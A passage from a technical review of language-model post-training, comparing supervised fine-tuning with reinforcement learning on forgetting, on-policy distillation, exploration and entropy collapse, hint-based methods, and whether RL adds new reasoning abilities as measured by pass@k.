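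Experiments with the small network also show that fixed data need not cause forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that were correct and as close as possible to the base model's own choices, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. On-policy sampling therefore seems to be a convenient way to find a solution close to the base model, but not the only way. For language models, such a dataset is hard to construct without on-policy sampling, because no one can list all the correct responses.

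### Learning and forgetting can have different causes

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The SFT solutions came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and had passed the correctness check used as the reward in RL. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

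| Task in training | SFT | REINFORCE, no advantages | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

On-policy data can explain why RL forgets less than SFT, but not why it learns more. REINFORCE forgot about as little as GRPO on two of the three tasks, so advantages don't explain why RL preserves earlier abilities. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Advantages did greatly improve learning. GRPO gained eight times as much as REINFORCE on Countdown, and REINFORCE gained less than SFT on all three tasks.

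A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. Across the two smaller models, all tasks and all methods, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. One 1-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing. After SFT on multiple-choice questions, its KL divergence was 48.4 and it lost 28.9 points on other tasks. KL values from different tasks may not be comparable, but a smaller KL divergence did not always mean less forgetting within a single task either. SFT on the model's own earlier solutions to the multiple-choice questions produced a smaller KL divergence, 39.3, and a larger loss, 34.6 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports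 another exception, in which an RL model ended up further from the base model than an SFT model but kept more of its earlier skills. The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is now stronger than the evidence that KL divergence explains why.

Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two probability peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL-like updates moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while SFT-like updates took probability from the old peak. But when the new target was far from anything the policy already did, the RL-like updates also began to cause forgetting.

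How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on which model wrote the solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions from a Qwen model to train another Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models, and the Gemma model forgot across a much wider range of tasks. The Qwen model trained on these solutions beat the RL models on one set of science questions outside its training.

### How fresh the attempts have to be

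Chen and colleagues sampled a model's own solutions once, then ran ordinary SFT on them, and found severe forgetting. By the formula above, this should have worked well, since correct samples from the initial model come from the closest perfect policy. The likely problem is that they drew only five responses per problem, and a model that trains repeatedly on so few learns those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from.

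In tests on two Qwen models, sampling new solutions from the model being trained at the start of each pass through the data was enough to remove most or all of the forgetting. Accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of SFT on a larger model's solutions. This takes much less compute than sampling at every update.

Other goals may need fresher data. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, training on older samples gave much worse results than training on fresh ones, although both had passed the same filter. The run with older samples refreshed its data once for every 50 training steps' worth of questions. The boundary between on-policy and fixed data is gradual, and Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse the full range of schedules, from generating new attempts after every gradient step to doing so only rarely.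 Between refreshes, the policy moves towards a fixed target, which is its earlier distribution reweighted by reward.

Training a model even on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. In the October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. The first update should be zero on average, because the data already match the model's distribution. But instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so the first updates change the model, after which the old samples are no longer on-policy.

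### On-policy distillation

The idea of having an expert comment on the learner's own behaviour is older than language models. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger to address the way errors compound in imitation learning. The learner acts, the expert names the right action in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the expert's answers so far. It therefore gets advice on the situations its own mistakes lead to. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited further loss, the bound on total mistakes grows linearly with the length of the task rather than quadratically.

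Asking people to correct every token would be impractical, but a stronger language model can do it cheaply. Agarwal and colleagues applied this to language models in 2023, in a paper also titled *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes an attempt $y$, and the teacher, $\pi_T$, computes the probability that it would have given each token. A common form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

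This is the KL penalty from the RL objective, with the teacher replacing the reference model and the reward removed. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore able to implement it by changing one line of an RL program.

Each token gets its own advantage, $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$. In the babysitting problem, attempt C multiplied 12 dollars by 50 minutes. Suppose the student gave "50" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.003. The advantage of that token is then $\ln(0.003/0.3)$, or about −4.6. The wrong answer, 600, gets almost no penalty, because both models give 600 a high probability after "12 × 50 =". The penalty therefore applies mainly to the step that caused the error, which outcome rewards can locate only by averaging over many attempts. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a real example about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases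 that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

The savings can be large, as shown by the following results, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the developers of Qwen3. Both later methods started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's fixed solutions. AIME 2024 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

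| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on a teacher's solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the computation. Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 solutions. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company extended the SFT trend and estimated that SFT would need about 2 million solutions to reach the same score. This would take 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. These ratios depend on the trend continuing, which the company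 did not test.

Thinking Machines Lab also compared RL and distillation more directly. It trained a base model with RL for 70 updates, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation. It nearly matched the teacher even when all its attempts were at a single problem. These figures leave out the computation for the RL run that produced the teacher. The lab concludes that RL spends most of its computation on finding a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on takes much less.

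On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses in further training. After the company trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal documents and chat data, its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

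### What the teacher's scores measure

On-policy distillation gets these results without a reward, which supports the view that the source of the data matters most. But its scores measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether the student's answers are correct.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved and trained it with its own pre-RL version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from RL. It lost those gains again when they replaced the teacher with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The larger teacher was better at the tasks than the smaller one but apparently had the same habits, which the student picked up in training.

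In other experiments, Li and colleagues found that teachers given additional RL were much more useful than teachers from the same training pipeline as the student. The teacher also had to reason in a similar way to the student. A base-model student learned more from a teacher trained with GRPO from a base model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size that scored about as well. They also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable towards the end of long attempts, which could be a serious problem for tasks with many steps.

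On-policy distillation shows that a student can learn without a reward if a suitable teacher exists. But that teacher has to be trained first, and the student's gains may still depend on a reward used in that training.

Several methods from 2026 use the final answer as well as the teacher's scores. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) estimated which change to each token would most improve the student's chance of success and compared it with the change the teacher's scores produced. The two agreed better on failed attempts than on successful ones, where much of the teacher's signal was noise. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) adjusts the teacher's influence on each token according to that token's estimated effect on the final reward. It makes this estimate from attempts already sampled during training.

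*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student, so the teacher does not have to be a larger model. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also receives the reference solution, and the teacher's token probabilities guide the student. The fixed solution therefore informs the training, but the student does not copy its text.

### Making SFT more like on-policy training

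Other methods keep the fixed solutions but adapt them to the model. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) leaves the SFT loss alone and resamples the solutions so that they look more like the model's own. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) has the model sample candidate tokens at each position of a reference solution and rewards it for matching the reference. If a match earns 1 and anything else 0, the average update is

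$$\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

which is the SFT update multiplied by the model's probability of the reference token. A reference token with probability 0.01 gets a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.99. The model therefore no longer changes most where the reference is least like its own writing. This also means that it learns little from a key step that it would rarely have taken. And the text before each token still comes from the reference, so the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

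*RASFT* uses the same weighting and adds whole attempts by the model. For each selected problem, it samples a few attempts and trains on the correct ones together with the expert's solution. If $\zeta$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the expert's solution gets the weight

$$W = W_{\min} + (1-\zeta)(W_{\max}-W_{\min})$$

before the method scales the weights to add up to 1. The expert has the most influence on problems that the model cannot yet solve. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

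| Training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.65% |
| SFT | 13.48% |
| SFT weighted by token probability | 24.19% |
| *RASFT* without the model's own attempts | 25.05% |
| *RASFT* | 27.72% |

Most of the improvement over SFT came from the weighting, which needs no sampled attempts. Including the model's own attempts added another 2.7 points, but without the weighting, the rest of the method raised SFT's score by less than a point. More attempts did not always help. Five per problem gave 29.33% and nine gave 26.37%, perhaps because the extra attempts left the expert's solution with too little weight. In a separate comparison on the same base model, *RASFT* averaged 23.47% and GRPO 20.25%. When a small model fails at many problems, expert solutions can evidently teach it something that its own attempts do not.

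## Exploration and what happens when every attempt fails

The fourth premise of the argument is that the model samples solutions missing from the training data. Papers usually call this exploration and contrast it with passively reading a reference solution. Whether the premise holds depends on what the model does when it explores and how often it succeeds.

### What exploration means here

In outcome-based RL, the model explores by sampling randomly from its own distribution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPE* that standard training relies on this randomness alone, so an unusual approach earns no extra reward.

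Classical RL methods often reward novelty directly. One of the best known, upper confidence bound (UCB), counts how often the learner has tried each action in each situation and adds a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) explains that this is intractable for sequences of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of only ten tokens. Almost every attempt would be new, so almost all would get the same bonus.

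The word "active" is accurate in one sense, since the policy determines which solutions the verifier scores. But the model does not decide what to investigate. The attempts in a group are independent draws, so the sixteenth takes no account of the fifteen before it. If a model answers 600 to the babysitting problem, its next attempt in the same group is just as likely to give 600 again. (A model can also search within a single response, as in the Countdown experiment, but RL can only reinforce such searches if the model already samples them.)

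### The chance of finding a correct solution

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 7 |
| 1% | 15% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 6,931 |

A problem gives no gradient when every attempt at it fails. *HDPO* (2026) calls such problems "cliffs". The model can improve on them only indirectly, when training on other problems changes shared parameters.

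Problems on which every attempt fails are common. Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set, and it solved fewer than half of them even once. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed 64,000 problems with eight attempts per problem at each step. Many had no correct attempts for long stretches of training, especially with a weaker model.

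A model can fail a problem many times in a row and still be able to solve it. Qu and colleagues collected hard problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, and on new attempts it succeeded 0.57% of the time. Even with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, a model fails 128 times in a row about half the time. Plain RL on the hard problems eventually raised the success rate to 13.6%. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until the model succeeded by luck, and then it learned quickly.

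Adding easy problems hurt performance on hard ones in Qu and colleagues' experiments. When they mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easy ones, the success rate on the hard ones reached only 8.2%, and with about 1,000 easy problems it reached 2.2%. They attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of RL to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of progress on others. Some of the loss with 1,000 easy problems may also have occurred because hard problems made up a smaller share of the training data. When they trained on one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, and an unrelated one slowed it a lot. These results are compatible with Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, in which easier problems helped, because those problems were shorter versions of the hard ones and used the same operation.

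### Entropy collapse

Exploration can also dry up during training. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

averaged over positions $s$ in the model's attempts. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in this number, after which the model's attempts at a problem become very similar. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a model to use a search tool, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The process feeds on itself, because RL makes successful attempts more likely, and the model then samples and reinforces them more often.

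Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with no measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy $R$ followed entropy closely along the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the curve ends at $b-a$, which would be the most that training could achieve. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

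The same team explains the fall with a formula for how one update changes entropy. If $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in the score of token $v$, then approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\ln\pi_\theta(v\mid s),\;\Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the options that were already likely gain the most. In the earlier example, the model chose methods A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The RL step changed their scores by +0.03, +0.18 and −0.21, which gives a covariance of +0.06, so entropy falls. The SFT step on A changed them by +0.90, −0.60 and −0.30, which gives a covariance of −0.24. Entropy therefore rises at first, because the reference solution uses a method the model rarely chose.

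The narrowing also spreads to problems the model has not solved. Song and colleagues counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during RL, and compared this with the number the base model solved in the same number of attempts without RL. RL was ahead at first but ended up solving fewer questions. If training on one question had no effect on the others, RL could not have fallen behind, because the model gets no reward gradient from a question until it solves it. They also found that RL reduced the number of different answers the model tried on unsolved questions. These results are a problem for premise 4, because sampling from the starting model found more correct answers than sampling during RL.

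Low entropy is not always a bad sign, however, because removing wrong attempts lowers entropy and raises accuracy at the same time. Cui and colleagues' curve therefore does not prove that losing entropy stops progress. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that accuracy could keep rising without any loss of entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six RL algorithms each, and the algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH problems from 48.6% to 61.0%.

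Yu, Li and Wu also grouped correct solutions by their mathematical strategy and found that the trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's variety. Models that kept more variety tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts. This is only suggestive, because they ran each setting only once, but the variety of correct strategies seems more useful to measure than entropy, which also counts the variety of mistakes.

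### Attempts to keep entropy up

The obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but Cui and colleagues found the results very sensitive to the bonus's weight. Weights of 0.001 and below did little, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

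Other remedies change GRPO's clipping limits. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the limit on increases in a token's probability made entropy rise. Loosening that limit lets rare but successful tokens gain more probability from each update.

Cui and colleagues propose two methods that target the tokens with the highest covariance. Within a batch, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few of these high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

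| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a looser limit on increases | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These gains may not be dependable. In Yu, Li and Wu's experiments, KL-Cov scored four points higher than GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model but one point lower on a 3-billion-parameter model. In their Clip-Cov run on the larger model, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses grew until they hit the length limit and almost none contained a final answer. Nearly every attempt then failed, so the model had little signal to recover from.

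Keeping entropy up does not help much with problems that the model almost never solves. Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus and a looser clipping limit on their hard problems. Both raised entropy sharply, but the model solved about as few problems as with ordinary RL. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts did worse than ordinary RL, and larger $k$ did worse still. This reward is also zero when every attempt fails.

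### Bringing demonstrations back

Several methods restore the training signal on hard problems by giving the model help from a person or a stronger model, but they use that help in different ways.

**Curricula near the edge of ability.** Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, draw up to 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems by how many it takes to get a correct one. "Frontier" problems take between 33 and 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems remain unsolved. Each round of training has three parts:

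1. Measure the difficulty of every problem for the current model.
2. Run SFT on a teacher's solutions to just 10 Frontier and 10 Beyond problems, chosen from the easier end of each band.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still produces some successes.

After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved across all the tests. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. On Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RL had higher first-attempt accuracy on MATH problems (46.2% against 34.4%). It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the curriculum and how much from the teacher's few solutions.

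**Partial solutions as hints.** A model that cannot start a problem may still be able to finish it when given the opening part of a solution. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average success rate on hard MATH problems rose from 9.1% with no hint to 79.0% with the longest hint. Many hint methods train the model on the hinted problem as if it were the real task, although the model will get no hints when it is used.

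Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, therefore trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the hard problems. As the hint for each problem, it looks for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the base model can solve the problem at least once. The model continues from this opening but never trains on its text. The table compares ways of using the same human solutions on the same hard problems, and its last column gives results on competition problems outside the training set.

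| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RL without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| SFT on the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT on the openings plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

Qu and colleagues propose that practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because it learns to finish from a promising intermediate point, and afterwards only has to reach some similar point by itself. While working from a hint, the model often goes back over earlier steps, so it also gets practice at points closer to the start. To test this explanation, they told the model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint. It then solved more of the hinted problems but did worse on the unhinted ones, as the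 explanation predicts.

**Switching to imitation.** In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use RL for a problem if at least one attempt earns a reward, and otherwise run SFT on a demonstration. They trained on five datasets and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat plain RL in 24 of the 35 combinations and lost in 10. For example, after training on GSM8K, SuperRL scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.3% for RL.

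It did worse with LIMO, a set of 817 deliberately hard problems, scoring 37.0% on LIMO itself compared with 44.1% for RL. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, it scored 18.5% compared with 30.0% for RL, while ordinary SFT followed by RL reached 38.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LIMO's small size and narrow range. Another possible reason is that the switch applies SFT to the problems where the demonstration is likely to differ most from the model's own writing, and SFT changes the model most on those problems.

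**Rewarding similarity to an expert.** Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split an expert's solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's,

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching elements in the two texts and $T$ is their combined length. The thinking does not affect the score. Because similarity is a matter of degree, attempts usually get different rewards even when none of them is right, so GRPO has something to compare.

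They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6% |
| RL on final answers | 24.5% |
| RL on similarity of the whole solution | 25.9% |
| RL on similarity of each step | 27.6% |
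| The same, then RL on final answers | 28.3% |

The weakness of this reward is that a step can closely resemble the expert's and still be wrong. In the pens problem, suppose the expert's step is "4 × 2 = 8". In a character-by-character comparison, the wrong step "4 × 2 = 9" scores 0.89, while the correct "2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8" scores only 0.54. Real steps are longer, which probably makes such cases less extreme, but the reward still favours the expert's route over other valid ones. The method can learn from problems where final answers provide no training signal, but it gives up two supposed advantages of outcome-based RL, the freedom to find other routes and the ability to train without step-level supervision.

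All four methods rely on solutions that the model did not find, so premise 4 needs a limit. Sampling can reach solutions missing from the data when the model already has a realistic chance of producing them. When it doesn't, finding one through more of the same sampling takes a lot of compute, and even a small part of someone else's solution can help more. But imitating the full solutions made the models worse in experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, so these results don't simply favor SFT. The solutions were most useful when they gave the model a starting point or a target for its own attempts.

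### Bonuses for new answers

Song and colleagues' approach needs no demonstrations. Counting whole solutions is hopeless, but a mathematics problem has relatively few plausible final answers. Even with a large number of attempts, their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. That makes a classical bonus practical again:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

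where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$. An answer gets the full bonus the first time and half of it the fourth time. A model could collect this bonus by attaching random answers to the same reasoning, so the update changes only the reasoning and leaves out the answer's own tokens.

With this bonus, models solved more of the training questions, but their test results did not consistently improve. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus leads the model to repeat answers already found to be wrong. In classical RL, a second visit can be worthwhile because rewards are often noisy, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more than four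 times. At the best point in training, this change raised first-attempt accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.5 points in all four combinations of model and dataset.

A different bonus penalises answers that repeat within the same group of attempts. The model explores less over the whole of training, since it could give the same eight answers every time, but its final output stays more varied. After training on DAPO problems with this bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 41.0% of test problems within 32 attempts, compared with 36.2% after training with GRPO.

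With these bonuses, the model's past answers affect what it tries next, which is closer to exploration in classical RL. Song and colleagues tested them on 996 very hard questions that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts. With either bonus, the model solved more of these questions during training than with GRPO, but none of the methods, including GRPO, meaningfully improved its test results.

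## New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

Song and colleagues' results on their hardest questions fit the third reply to the argument for RL, which is that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Other experiments seem to show models learning through RL to do things they could not do before. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from different ideas of what counts as a new ability.

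### Two definitions

Under one definition, a trained model has a new ability if it solves a problem that the base model failed in all of $k$ attempts, for some large $k$ such as 256. Cai and colleagues use this definition to interpret their curriculum results. If the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same number of attempts, RL has extended what it can do, whereas a gain in first-attempt accuracy alone means that RL has only shifted probability among solutions the model already had.

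The definition needs a cutoff because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) sets the cutoff at a success rate of roughly 0.1% to 1%. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate is below 1.2% with 95% confidence.

Under the other definition, which is based on method, a model has a new ability if it can combine skills that it previously used only separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a definition of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

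Whether RL has given a model a new ability can depend on how "new ability" is defined. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model solves the problem 45% of the time. This counts as a new ability if the test is whether the base model ever succeeds in 256 samples, even though the trained model carries out the same steps in the same order as before.

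Suppose a model can convert units and work out discounts, but combines the two in only 2% of its attempts at a problem that needs both. At least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed, so the combination counts as an old ability under the sampling definition, even if RL turns this rare success into a general procedure for combining skills.

### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

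If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts per question, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. For instance, with two correct attempts out of eight, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

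Kim and colleagues give an example with three questions, presented here as a model before and after RL.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| After | 90% | 90% | 0.3% | 60% | 66% | 85% |

RL can raise a model's accuracy by ten points and still leave it behind the base model when each gets two attempts per question. On any single question, higher accuracy always means higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. So if a base model overtakes its RL-trained version at some $k$, RL must have lowered the model's accuracy on at least one question.

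### Base models that overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained versions were more accurate on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

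They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Updates | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
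| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

On new Omni-MATH problems, most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Five other RL algorithms ended between 67.0% and 69.7% at pass@256, close to the base model's 69.1%. A moderate number of RL updates therefore seems to leave the range of solvable problems about the same, and longer training on the same problems narrows it. Loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the RL model still fell behind the base model at large $k$.

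On 30 problems from AIME 2024, the RL model solved 19 problems at least once. The base model solved all of those and four others. (Some successes at large $k$ are lucky guesses, but programs that pass a full set of tests rarely are, and the results for programming look the same.)

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths that the RL model uses. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average of $-\ln\pi$ over a response's tokens. On two AIME problems, the RL model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses. This is weak evidence, both because it covers only two problems and because a response can have low perplexity but still depend on a choice that the base model almost never makes. For example, in a response of 1,000 tokens, replacing one certain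 token with one of probability 0.001 raises perplexity by only 0.7%, but makes the response a thousand times less likely.

### Why the hardest questions gain least

Kim and colleagues sorted 500 MATH problems into bands by how often a 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved them in 256 attempts, then sorted them again after RL. Of the 78 problems the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, 65 moved into the highest band and only one moved down. Of the 18 problems it had solved one to four times, 11 stayed in that band and three dropped to zero.

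They attribute this to interference from easier problems, much like the interference Qu and colleagues found. The three problems that dropped to zero are weak evidence, though, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no success in a fresh set of 256 attempts, even if the model has not changed. The contrast between the two bands is the clearer finding.

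Another result from the same study suggests that RL does more than make the model sample the base model's good solutions more often. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct solutions per problem, test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RL model's solutions instead raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL model's 74.8%. The RL model's correct solutions were evidently better training data than the base model's. They were not noticeably longer and contained fewer phrases like "let's verify", so Kim and colleagues could not identify what made them better.

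The experiment shows only that these solutions were rare in the base model's distribution, though Kim and colleagues infer that they were absent. It also shows a limit of pass@k, because two models can solve the same problems at least once and still differ a lot in how they solve them.

### Combining known skills

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues comes from controlled tasks, where researchers know what a model has learned before RL begins. Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that transform strings. If $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles its first letter, then $g(f(x))$ turns "cat" into "ttac". After RL on some compositions, the model could compute others it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The ability also transferred to a second task for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced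 none of these results.

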